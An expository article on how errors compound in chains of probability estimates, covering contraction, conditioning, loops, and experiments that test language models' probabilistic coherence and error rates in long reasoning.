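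The √n rule depends on the links' errors being independent, and a shared prompt or a shared misreading can make them correlated. A correlation of 0.1 between the errors of every pair of links raises the typical relative error at fifty links from 16% to 38%. In still longer chains, the error grows almost in proportion to n, as it would with a bias.

Sampling noise also produces residuals, even when a model's answers are consistent on average. Suppose a model estimates the probability of each of ten links as 0.9, using 225 samples per link, and estimates the probability of the whole chain directly from another 225. The product is typically off by about 0.025 and the direct estimate by about 0.032, so the residual between them is typically about 0.04. A single residual of that size is therefore not evidence of persistent inconsistency.

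### Beliefs that each step passes on

Some systems don't multiply a chain's links together. They keep a belief about the present, update it at each step and discard the earlier ones. Suppose a water plant has a pump that, if it works today, works tomorrow with a probability of 0.95. If it is broken today, mechanics have it working by tomorrow with a probability of 0.15. A system that gives a probability of x that the pump works today should give tomorrow a probability of

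0.95x + 0.15(1 − x) = 0.15 + 0.8x

If x is too high by 0.10, tomorrow's estimate is too high by only 0.08. This shrinking of the error is called contraction. It happens because a working pump may break and a broken one may get repaired, so today's state matters less tomorrow.

In general, suppose each step multiplies the old error by α and adds a new error of at most ε. After n steps, the error is at most

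ε + αε + α²ε + … + αⁿ⁻¹ε

If α is below 1, this sum never exceeds ε/(1−α), however long the chain. If α is exactly 1, it equals nε. If α is above 1, it grows exponentially. With ε = 0.01, the limits are:

| α | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.57 | no limit below 1 |

An error in a probability can't exceed 1, so exponential growth can describe only the early part of a chain.

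For the pump, α is the difference between 0.95 and 0.15. For a fact that never changes, such as whether a laboratory contaminated a sample last spring, the two probabilities are 1 and 0, so α is 1 and the system carries every old error forward in full. The difference between two probabilities can't be larger than 1, so this kind of averaging never enlarges an error. An α above 1 must come from something else, such as evidence or faulty reasoning.

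*Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013; first presented in 1998) extends this result to systems with many possible states. Boyen and Koller measure how much the probabilities of the next state overlap for each pair of starting states. Whether the pump is working or broken today, it has at least a 0.15 chance of working tomorrow and at least a 0.05 chance of being broken, so the overlap is 0.20. They call the smallest overlap for any pair of states the minimal mixing rate, γ. For the pump, 1 − γ, known as Dobrushin's coefficient, is 0.8, the same as α.

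Boyen and Koller prove that one step multiplies the relative entropy between two beliefs by at most 1 − γ. Relative entropy measures the loss from using one distribution when another is true. If each step also adds an error of at most ε, the expected error never exceeds ε/γ.

They needed this result because exact beliefs about a complex system can be too large to store. Their method approximates the belief after every step by treating groups of variables as independent, which adds a new error each time. They tested it on a model of freeway traffic with ten variables in two groups of five. Over 1,000 steps, the error averaged 0.0007, peaked at 0.065 and did not tend to grow. On a model of a water purification plant, the error averaged 0.006 over 3,000 steps and stayed below 0.06, apart from one spike to 0.14.

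The theory guaranteed far less than this. For the traffic model, Boyen and Koller could show only that γ was at least about 0.00000004, which limits the accumulated error to 25 million times the error of a single step. Large systems tend to have a tiny γ because two very different states rarely lead to the same next state. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that errors stay small in practice than the theorem is. The error also depended on how the approximation grouped the variables. Dividing the ten traffic variables into three groups without regard to how they influenced each other raised the average error from 0.0006 to 0.13.

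Contraction makes a belief about the present less wrong, but it does not do the same for a running product. Each link at 0.9 multiplies both the old absolute error and the product itself by 0.9, so α is below 1 but the relative error carries forward in full. This is why the gap in the first table shrinks in long chains while the ratio keeps growing.

### Do language models amplify their own errors?

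The opposite assumption, that errors expand, underlies a theory of reasoning traces by Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*. They describe each reasoning step by the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it produces the next step. At each step, the deviation from an ideal line of reasoning grows by a factor ρ and picks up random noise with variance σ². If λ is the natural logarithm of ρ, the variance reaches a threshold Ψ after

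N* ≈ (1/2λ) × ln(1 + Ψ(e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²)

steps. They call N* the maximum effective reasoning length.

The result depends heavily on ρ. Suppose the threshold is 100 times the variance that one step adds. If ρ is 1.105, the variance reaches the threshold after about 16 steps. If ρ is 1, it takes 100 steps. If ρ is 0.905, the variance levels off at about 5.5 times the variance one step adds and never reaches the threshold.

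Li and colleagues assume that ρ > 1 is typical of complex tasks in which a model expands on ideas, but they don't measure ρ. Adding ideas to an argument is different from enlarging the errors already in it, so the expansion of ideas is weak support for the assumption.

The paper's calibration suggests that errors shrink under ordinary conditions. It estimates λ as −2.5 + 0.85 times the attention entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its attention over the earlier text, so errors grow only when the entropy exceeds 2.94. The paper's worked example gives a baseline entropy of 0.8, which makes λ about −1.8, so each step would remove about 84% of the existing error. The paper also notes that a model can repair accumulated errors when its attention is focused. In the same example, the entropy jumps to 3.2 when the reasoning goes wrong. The formula then gives a λ of 0.22, although the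 paper reports 0.45.

The calibration doesn't establish contraction either. Annotators marked the first step where each trace departed from correct reasoning. Li and colleagues then labelled all earlier steps "stable" and all later ones "unstable", and fitted the formula to separate the two groups. The fit can show that attention is more spread out after a mistake, but because nobody measured the same error at more than one step, it can't show whether a small error grows or shrinks from one step to the next.

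They also report a correlation of 0.88 between the accumulated estimates of λ and the distance of the model's hidden states from GPT-4o's, which served as the ideal. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's hidden states, so it is unclear what this distance measures. In any case, two quantities that both tend to rise along a trace can be strongly correlated whether errors expand or merely add up.

There is also a problem with how the paper interprets N*. In the appendix, the growth factor is the most that any step could stretch an error in any direction, so the resulting formula gives an upper bound on the variance. If the bound reaches the threshold at step 16, the actual variance may reach it much later or never. Under the paper's assumptions, the variance stays within the threshold for chains up to length N*, but longer chains may also work.

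The observed failures fit several explanations. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, Li and colleagues found that success held up in chains of fewer than 20 steps and fell below 10% in longer ones. For Mistral-7B, a smaller model, the drop came at about 12 steps. Errors that expand at each step could cause such drops, but errors that only add up also cross a fixed threshold eventually. A constant chance ε that each step is wrong would also make the success rate fall, as (1−ε)ⁿ over n steps, even if no error expands.

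A direct test would change one intermediate estimate by a known amount, let the model continue, and measure how large the change is after one, two and ten further steps. Until someone runs this test on a given kind of chain, it isn't safe to assume either that errors grow or that they shrink.

### Dividing by a small probability

Conditioning can turn a small error into a large one in a single step. Suppose the plant's main pump has a 0.02 probability of failing in a given month, and the probability that both it and its backup fail is 0.005. The backup then fails in 0.005/0.02, or a quarter, of the months when the plant needs it. If a model estimates the first probability correctly but puts the second at 0.015, it is off by only 0.01. But its estimates imply that the backup fails in three quarters of those months, an error of 0.5.

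Dividing by P(B) multiplies an error in P(A and B) by 1/P(B), which is 2 when P(B) is 0.5 and 50 when P(B) is 0.02. An error in P(B) distorts the result too. If the model also underestimates the main pump's failure rate as 0.01, the implied probability that the backup fails when the main pump does is 0.015/0.01, or 1.5. The incoherence is at least easy to notice here, because a probability can't exceed 1 and both pumps can't fail together more often than the main pump fails.

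The longer a chain gets, the less likely it is that all its links hold. Suppose a system calculates each new conditional probability by dividing its estimate for the first n + 1 links by its estimate for the first n. If each link has a probability of 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the numerator shifts the conditional by about 0.03 after ten links and 0.08 after twenty. After fifty, it could shift the conditional by 1.9, which is meaningless because probabilities only range from 0 to 1. The error grows exponentially even though every estimate for the chain as a whole stays within 0.01 of the truth. Asking the system for the conditional directly avoids the division, though that answer may have errors of its own.

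A test for inconsistency can make a large error in a conditional probability look small. Paleka and colleagues check conditionals with the chain rule, which multiplies instead of dividing. Suppose a model puts the probability that the main pump fails in a given month at 0.02, the probability that the backup fails if the main pump does at 0.25, and the probability that both fail at 0.015. The first two estimates imply that both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, so the residual is only 0.01. But the last estimate implies a conditional probability of 0.015 / 0.02 = 0.75, which differs from the model's direct estimate by 0.5. De Bona and Staffel's betting measure also counts this inconsistency as small, because it weights errors in a conditional by the probability of its condition. That weighting makes sense before anyone knows whether the main pump will fail, but once it has failed,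 the full error of 0.5 applies.

Bayes' theorem involves the same kind of division. Suppose a hypothesis has a true probability of 0.01 and a model's estimate is 0.02. Then evidence arrives that is 99 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The correct probability rises to 0.50 and the model's to 0.67, so the error grows from 0.01 to 0.17. On the log-odds scale, the gap is 0.70 both before and after the evidence, because the evidence adds the same amount to both values.

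Boyen and Koller measure error by relative entropy because a single observation can enlarge the ordinary distance between probabilities without limit. Relative entropy does not grow on average when the system makes an observation, provided the average weights each possible observation by its true probability. A surprising observation can still produce a large error, which later contracting steps would then shrink. In their experiments, observations made the error fluctuate more but usually lowered its average.

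### Open chains and loops

Bias, noise and expansion make estimates inaccurate. Whether estimates can also fail to fit together depends partly on which claims they connect.

Suppose a model considers claims A, B and C in neighbouring pairs. For A and B, it gives the probabilities of all four combinations of true and false, and it does the same for B and C. If both sets of numbers imply the same probability for B, a joint distribution for all three claims always exists. *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021) describes the construction as gluing the two distributions together where they overlap:

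P(A, B, C) = P(A, B) × P(B, C) / P(B)

The same step attaches D to C, then E to D, and so on. A chain of any length is coherent as long as the claim shared by each pair and the next has the same probability in both.

Small disagreements between pairs add up but don't amplify each other. Suppose the first pair implies a probability of 0.62 for B and the second implies 0.60. The second pair can be corrected by moving 0.02 of its probability from cases where B is false to cases where B is true, without changing whether C is true in any of them. The probability of C stays the same, so the correction doesn't affect the next pair. In a chain of 100 such disagreements, no pair needs to change by more than 0.02 to make the chain coherent.

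This guarantee does not hold for a loop. For example, three judges might each vote to uphold or overturn a verdict, and a model might give each pair of judges a 0.7 probability of disagreeing. These three estimates are inconsistent, although any two of them are compatible. At least two judges must vote the same way, so at most two of the three pairs can disagree. The three probabilities can therefore sum to at most 2, but here they sum to 2.1. The model could still give each judge a 0.5 chance of upholding the verdict in every estimate, so checking that neighbouring estimates agree about the judge they share would not detect the inconsistency.

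In 1960, the Swiss mathematician Ernst Specker turned an extreme case of this into a parable, which *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010) retells. A seer shows his daughter's suitors three closed boxes and lets them open two. Whichever two they open, one contains a gem and the other is empty. No fixed arrangement of gems could produce this result, because at least two of the three boxes would both contain a gem or both be empty.

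Vorob'ev (1962), in *Consistent Families of Measures and Their Extensions*, proved exactly when agreement on shared claims guarantees a joint distribution, including for groups of three or more claims. His test picks a group with at least one claim that appears in no other group, deletes every such claim from it, and repeats. If this eventually removes every claim, any estimates that agree where the groups overlap have a joint distribution. If it stops before then, some estimates that agree on every overlap fit no joint distribution. In an open chain, the claim at the end belongs to only one pair, so removal can start there and work inwards. In a loop, every claim belongs to two pairs, so removal can't begin. *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014) notes that database theorists use an equivalent condition called acyclicity.

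Longer loops can allow higher probabilities of a mismatch between neighbouring claims. In a loop with an odd number of claims, n, at least one neighbouring pair must match, so the mismatch probabilities can sum to at most n − 1. With five claims, that allows an average of 0.8 per pair, so five estimates of 0.7 can be coherent. With an even number of claims, every neighbouring pair can differ, because the answers can alternate between yes and no.

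Another limit matters more for systems that pass a claim through many small changes. Suppose a model rewrites a claim 19 times and estimates a 0.01 probability that each rewrite changes whether the claim is true. The first and last versions can differ in truth value only if at least one rewrite changed it, so by the union bound, the probability that they differ is at most 0.19. If the model also compares the two versions directly and estimates a 0.30 probability that they differ, its estimates are incoherent. The 19 small estimates are consistent with each other, so the inconsistency arises only when the model adds the direct comparison.

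*The Exclusivity Principle and the Set of Quantum Correlations* (2015) gives the complete list of such limits for a loop of yes-or-no questions. A loop of n questions has 2ⁿ⁻¹ limits, so three questions have four and ten have 512. For the three judges, one limit is that the three pairs' probabilities of disagreeing sum to at most 2. The other three limits are that no pair's probability of disagreeing can exceed the sum of the other two pairs' probabilities.

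Loops can also lead to inconsistent probabilities in belief propagation, an algorithm that calculates probabilities in a network by repeatedly updating each variable from its neighbours. *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022) gives an example with three variables in a loop, where no joint distribution could produce the pairwise probabilities that the algorithm returns. It adds that this need not be a serious problem. As with the coin whose two sides have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51, each number may still be close to the truth.

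## Experiments that ask models for linked probabilities

To measure residuals, researchers ask a model several linked questions, each in a separate conversation, so that the model cannot adjust one answer to fit another. The most recent experiment of this kind, Potash's test of October 2026, also measures how far each answer is from the truth.

### A direct answer and a sum over hidden causes

In one of Potash's items, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Careful sources get 85% of their reports right and careless ones 55%. The model sees how many of a source's past reports were correct, but not which kind of source it is. Given these records, a paper called the Vigoum Gazette has a 0.258 probability of being careful. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability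 must be

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

This weighted average is an instance of the law of total probability. Potash asks the model for all five numbers separately and calculates the difference between its direct answer and the sum calculated from its other four answers.

Other items involve a pump with one of three faults, a table of battery tests, or a claim with several parts. Some items include every probability, so the model only has to calculate the answer. In others, the model is told only that a symptom "usually" occurs or that most sources are careful, and has to supply the numbers itself. Potash generated all the items from known probabilities, so every question has an exact correct answer. He gave seven models the same 1,590 prompts.

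| Model | Mean residual (log-odds) | Mean gap (percentage points) | Persistent inconsistency (log-odds) | Noise (log-odds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
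| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, and the difference between them may be due to chance. Both were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku. A minority of large misses accounts for much of each average. The median gap was only 0.3 percentage points for GPT and 3.3 for Haiku.

### Noise and persistent inconsistency

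The last two columns of the table come from 83 comparisons that Potash repeated in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". The variation among the three residuals gives the noise. Their average still contains a third of the noise variance, which Potash subtracts to get the persistent inconsistency. Both columns are root mean squares, which give large misses extra weight. DeepSeek's persistent inconsistency can therefore exceed its mean residual, because the model was exact on most items and consistently off on a few.

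GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual and about the same noise. GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so its inconsistency is mostly noise. Gemini's residuals scatter around values other than zero, so part of its inconsistency persists across wordings.

Potash detects persistent inconsistency in Haiku, Gemini and DeepSeek, and much less in GPT. The estimate for Opus is 0.00, but the data are compatible with values up to 0.14, so they don't show that Opus is more consistent than GPT. The persistent inconsistency also varies by question. A model may answer too high on one and too low on the next, so subtracting a fixed amount from every answer would not help much.

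In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers yes/no and multiple-choice questions with a probability instead of text. They gave it 480 pairs of questions, each pair asking whether a label applied to a text and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. They also sent identical requests twice to measure random variation, which by itself would produce an average error of only 0.013, so most of Jev's inconsistency is not random variation of this kind.

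It may still partly be sensitivity to wording. When three labels are possible, "the label is not X" means the same as "the label is either Y or Z", but Jev's answers to these two versions differed by 0.060 on average. Potash's rewording can reveal such differences, which repeating a request word for word would miss.

Older failure rates are harder to interpret. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues gave o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model released that year, pairs of forecasting questions with the same meaning. More than half of the pairs failed the consistency test. The researchers didn't measure how much the model's answers vary between runs, so this result and those for other consistency rules combine noise with persistent inconsistency.

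### Stated numbers, vague words and claims with several parts

When an item with a single claim stated all the probabilities, every model's mean residual was at most 0.055 in Potash's test. The models could do the arithmetic. Their answers diverged more when they had to turn words into numbers, and for some of them much more when the claim also had several parts:

| Model | Pump faults, in words | One claim from several sources, in words | Claim with several parts, in words | Claim with several parts, all numbers stated |
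| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Haiku's residual was about seven times as large for claims with several parts as for pump faults. The number of links may not be the only cause, because the multi-part items also require the model to judge how reliable several sources are. Items with one claim and several sources share that difficulty, so they make a fairer comparison. The residual for multi-part claims is roughly double the residual for these items in Haiku and Gemini, and almost the same in GPT.

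The rule Potash applies to these claims also has fewer links than the claims have parts. One of his examples says that a fictional publisher has its headquarters in a certain building, that it publishes an author called Corwin Ashby, and that Ashby's books cover the Cold War and several other subjects. The hidden cause is whether the second part is true. If that part is false, the whole claim is false, so one of the two terms in the sum is zero. The other term is the probability that the publisher publishes Ashby, 0.487, times the probability of the whole claim given that it does, 0.939. The check is therefore a chain rule with two factors, and it would still have two if the claim had five parts.

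Potash's claims have two to five parts, but he doesn't report results by number of parts. Each model answered only 20 such items in each version, which is too few to split into four groups.

### Residuals, errors and the length of reasoning

In Potash's test, answers with large residuals also tended to be wrong, which makes the residual a useful warning sign. For each model, he ranked the answers by residual and by error and calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It was between 0.40 and 0.62 for all seven models. Direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with a residual of at most 0.1.

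Part of this relationship is arithmetic, since two answers that lie far apart can't both be close to the truth. The residual also doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth. When the two answers disagreed strongly, the sum over causes was closer 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Replacing every direct answer with the sum would therefore help Gemini and hurt Haiku.

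Sometimes a model answers all the component questions correctly and gets only the direct question wrong. One item gives test results for 300 batteries and asks how likely a battery is to last if technicians charge it slowly, whichever production line it came from. In the records, technicians mostly used slow charging on batteries from the older line, which coped with it best. As a result, 67.35% of the slowly charged batteries lasted, but the correct answer is 60.5%. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, although its answers to the component questions were all correct and implied 60.5%.

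Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy across models instead of within them. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened. Models that broke the two-link chain rule more badly were also less accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from prediction-market websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. Other rules tracked accuracy much less closely. For a claim and its negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, respectively. Paleka and colleagues note that better models may simply do well on both tests. Potash's comparison within each model is therefore stronger evidence that a residual identifies bad answers.

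Longer reasoning did not make the models in Potash's test more coherent. The two most coherent models used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer. Grok, GLM and Gemini used between 4,400 and 7,200 and did worse, while DeepSeek used about 16,900 and came third. Since these models differ in many other ways, Potash also compared the three wordings of each repeated question. The wording that produced more reasoning did not have a detectably larger or smaller residual for any model, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13. These figures concern how much a model writes before it gives a single probability, so they provide little evidence about a system that uses one probability to produce the next, where the number of links grows instead.

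### From two links to three

Paleka and colleagues directly compared chains of two links with chains of three. Their ten checks covered a claim and its negation, two wordings of one question, a claim and its consequence, four rules for "and" and "or", the chain rule at both lengths, and the law of total probability. For each check, they used 200 sets of linked questions based on prediction markets and 300 based on news articles.

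Paleka and colleagues scored every set in two ways. The first is the bettor's guaranteed profit, with a cutoff of 0.01. The second is the residual divided by the spread that random sampling would give it, with a cutoff of 0.129, or 2.58 × 0.05. A consistent forecaster's residual would be more than 2.58 standard deviations from zero only about once in a hundred times, and 0.05 corresponds to estimating each probability from 400 samples. They chose 0.05 to make the two cutoffs agree on simple cases, not by measuring any model's noise.

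For o1-mini, the share of sets that failed was:

| Questions and measure | Two links | Three links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction markets, profit | 41% | 30% |
| Prediction markets, noise | 52% | 45% |
| News articles, profit | 66% | 54% |
| News articles, noise | 70% | 71% |

Adding a third link can narrow the gap just because the product shrinks, so a narrower gap doesn't show that the model has become more consistent. To see the effect on each measure, suppose a model gives each link a probability of 0.4 but answers questions about the whole chain as if each link had 0.3.

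| | Two links | Three links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product of the links | 0.160 | 0.064 |
| Direct answer | 0.090 | 0.027 |
| Gap | 0.070 | 0.037 |
| Ratio | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Residual in log-odds | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Profit (cutoff 0.01) | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Noise measure (cutoff 0.129) | 0.175 | 0.173 |

The disagreement about each link is the same in both chains. The two-link chain fails the profit measure and the three-link chain passes it. Both fail the noise measure with almost the same score, because its allowance for random error shrinks with the product. The longer chain is clearly worse in log-odds. Failure rates on the news questions follow this pattern: as chains get longer, the rates drop under the profit measure and don't change under the noise measure.

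Shrinking products may not fully explain the drop in failures. On the prediction-market questions, the failure rate under the noise measure also fell, from 52% to 45%, although with 200 sets per check a difference of that size could be chance. Paleka and colleagues also used different questions for the two-link and three-link sets, rather than adding a link to the two-link chains, so the longer chains may have been easier in some other way.

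### Biases that add up

As the earlier calculations showed, a chain's error grows much faster if the links are all off in the same direction. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested whether the estimates of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 were off in a consistent direction. They used a method that Costello and Watts had applied to people in 2014, which combines probabilities into expressions that must equal zero under the rules of probability. Two examples are P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) and P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B). Zhu and Griffiths applied these expressions to 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025.

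As with people, the total depended on the number of plus and minus terms. It averaged close to zero with equal numbers of each, was too high with one more plus than minus, and was higher still with two more. Zhu and Griffiths explain this by a pull towards 0.5, as if the model mixed each estimate with a prior guess. Each plus term then adds a small excess, and each minus term cancels one. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would get the balanced sums exactly right, so an inconsistent model can pass a test that uses them.

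The same pull would have a larger effect on a chain. Suppose the true probability of each step, given all the earlier steps, is 0.9, and the model moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.5, including its direct answer for the whole chain. Its estimate for each step is then 0.86.

| Links | Product of link answers | Direct answer | Gap | Residual in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
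| 2 | 0.740 | 0.779 | 0.039 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.706 | 0.070 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.470 | 0.581 | 0.111 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.221 | 0.364 | 0.143 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.159 | 0.110 | 1.30 |

This model behaves the same way at every chain length, but its residual in log-odds is six times as large at twenty links as at two. The residual differs by only 0.10 between two links and three, which would be hard to detect given the noise that Potash measured.

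The evidence from newer models supports a shared bias in general better than it supports this particular one. Li and colleagues asked Jev separately about each of three labels, exactly one of which applied, so the three probabilities should have summed to 1. Their sum averaged 1.14 and exceeded 1 for 159 of the 160 texts, which means each probability was too high by 0.047 on average. This excess is counted once in the sum for a label and its negation, and three times in the sum for all three labels. This is a measured case of a small bias growing in proportion to the number of estimates, though only from one to three, and Li and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

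A pull towards 0.5 would explain why Jev's answers about single labels, which should average 1/3, were too high. It would also make answers that should average 2/3 too low. Jev's answers to "either Y or Z" were too low by 0.043, but its answers to "not X" were too high by 0.007.

The direction of the bias can also depend on how researchers obtain the probability. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, a set of questions and recorded the probability that its next word was "yes". They also had it write a probability for the same questions. The probabilities of a label and its negation should sum to 1. With the first method, they summed to 0.74 on average, and the model rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs. With the second, they summed to 1.05 on average. A bias measured with one method may therefore not apply to a system that uses the other.

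In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) described 60 everyday, business, health and other situations to 16 models and asked separately for the chance of success and of failure. Each model erred in a consistent direction. The sum of the two answers exceeded 100% by 4 to 17 points for fourteen models, and fell short by 5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The bias disappeared when the question stated the underlying rate, which agrees with Potash's finding that models are most consistent when the numbers are given.

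Cho and Koshiyama interpret a total above 100% as optimism, but it can also mean that a model gives high numbers in general. GPT-5.4-mini's answers averaged about 57% for success and 56% for failure. In a chain, this tendency would inflate every link, as in the earlier example of links estimated at 0.92 instead of 0.90. A pull towards 0.5 lowers the estimates for likely links instead, so there is no general rule for whether a long product will be too high or too low.

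Potash's rule can hide a shared bias, so the small leans he found shared by all items don't show that errors in a chain mostly cancel. Suppose a model adds 0.05 to its direct answer and to its answer under each cause. If the probabilities of the causes sum to 1, as they nearly did in his test, the weighted average also rises by 0.05 and the residual stays at zero. A shared bias does not generally cancel this way in a product. In the claims with several parts, where the sum can reduce to a product, some models had larger leans. Haiku's direct answers leaned 0.22 above the sum when the items stated all the numbers, and Gemini's leaned 0.32 below it when the items used words.

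### Added evidence and added conditions

Models may compare two probabilities correctly and still update their estimates inconsistently as evidence accumulates. Cho and Koshiyama tested five models from late 2025 and early 2026 for both kinds of error. The models rated "A and B" as more likely than A alone in 0 to 10% of cases. When the researchers strengthened the evidence for or against an outcome in four steps, the models' estimates reversed direction in 27 to 47% of cases.

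They conclude that training corrects one-step consistency more easily than consistency over several steps. The numbers support this only weakly, because four levels of evidence involve three comparisons, each of which can fail. If one failed comparison is enough for a reversal and comparisons fail independently, a failure rate of 10 to 19% per comparison would produce the reported range. That rate is still higher than the one for conjunctions, but the gap is much smaller than the raw figures suggest.

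The two checks also differ in strictness. Any answer for "A and B" that is no higher than the answer for A passes, even zero. When Paleka and colleagues checked both the lower and upper Fréchet bounds, o1-mini failed 24% and 23% of the time on their two sets of questions. It failed the two-link chain rule, which allows only one value, far more often. In the evidence test, a reversal is inconsistent only if each step actually strengthens the case, because no law of probability requires an estimate to rise with each new piece of evidence.

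The probability of the last link in a long chain is also conditional on all the earlier links. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, studied the case of a single condition. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states, rather than asking the models for probabilities. The probes estimated how strongly each of 12 open-weight models treated a statement as true, false or neither. The researchers applied them to statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and to sentences of the form "Given x, P".

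Dies and colleagues found that at most 0.21% of the pairs they measured were exactly coherent under a version of the probability rules that allows for statements that are neither true nor false. But the changes needed to make a pair coherent were small, typically 0.015 per number for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings. They caution that even small changes could move a belief across the threshold at which they count it as held.

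Dies and colleagues also measured how often a belief stayed above that threshold after they added a condition that the model did not regard as false. The belief stayed above it for 88% of conditions with cities, 74% with word meanings and 71% with medicines. Most of the conditions concerned some other city, word or medicine, so they should have made little difference. If an irrelevant condition can lower a probability this much, the earlier links in a long chain might do so too. But some of the drops may come from the probes, because the shares were much closer to 100% when they estimated the conditional probabilities by a second method.

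### What a test of longer chains would need

None of these six studies reports a separate result for a chain longer than three links. A test of whether inconsistency grows with length would have to extend the same chain, for example from two links to four, eight, sixteen and thirty-two. At each length, researchers would ask for the probability of each new link given all the earlier ones, and for a direct estimate of the whole chain so far. They would need several wordings of each question to separate noise from persistent inconsistency, and known probabilities to identify which answer was wrong. Such a test need not be expensive, since Potash's entire run of 1,590 prompts cost about $4 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $18 for Claude Opus 5.5.

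It would be harder to separate the effect of a chain's length from the effect of its probability falling as it gets longer. Potash excluded questions whose answers were below 0.1 or above 0.9, because estimates near 0 or 1 look consistent almost automatically. If each link had a probability of 0.9, that rule would exclude every chain of more than 21 links, because the whole chain's probability would be below 0.1. One solution is to make the links more likely as the chain gets longer, so that the whole chain always has a probability of 0.5. Each link would then need a probability of 0.71 in a chain of two links, 0.93 in a chain of ten and 0.977 in a chain of thirty.

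At that point rounding becomes a problem. When Li and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B write its probabilities, 70% of its 960 answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. A model that rounded each of thirty links from 0.977 to 0.95 would give the whole chain a probability of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Researchers would therefore have to run chains with fixed links and chains with a fixed total, and report the gap, the ratio and the log-odds residual for each.

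## Experiments that lengthen the chain of reasoning

Researchers have tested much longer chains on tasks whose steps are either right or wrong, such as adding a list of numbers. These experiments show how the risk of a mistake grows with the number of steps and whether one mistake makes the next more likely, but they can't measure coherence.

### A constant chance of error

Suppose a model gets each step of a task wrong with probability ε, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The model gets the first step right with probability 1 − ε, the first two with probability (1 − ε)², and so on. Hence

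P(all n steps right) = (1 − ε)ⁿ

To find the length that the model completes half the time, set this to 0.5 and take logarithms:

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε)

For small ε, this is about 0.69/ε.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same formula and note that it rises steeply near perfect accuracy. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% takes a model from 69 steps to 138, while raising it from 90% to 90.5% adds less than half a step. A task ten times as long requires about a tenth of the error rate for the same chance of success.

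The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the model never corrects a mistake. If the model corrected half of its mistakes in time, it could complete chains about twice as long.

The formula requires only that each step's accuracy, given that all earlier steps were right, stays constant. The steps don't have to be fully independent. By the chain rule, the probability of a run without mistakes is the product of these conditional accuracies. What happens after the first mistake doesn't matter, because the run has already failed.

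For example, suppose a model errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 20% of steps after it. It completes 50 steps without a mistake 60.5% of the time, the same as if its error rate had stayed at 1%, but it averages 2.5 mistakes per run instead of 0.5. Someone who measured its accuracy at each step would see it fall from 99% to about 92%. If they multiplied those 50 accuracies together, they would wrongly estimate that only 8% of runs are free of mistakes.

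### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so that only its length would make it hard. They gave a model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

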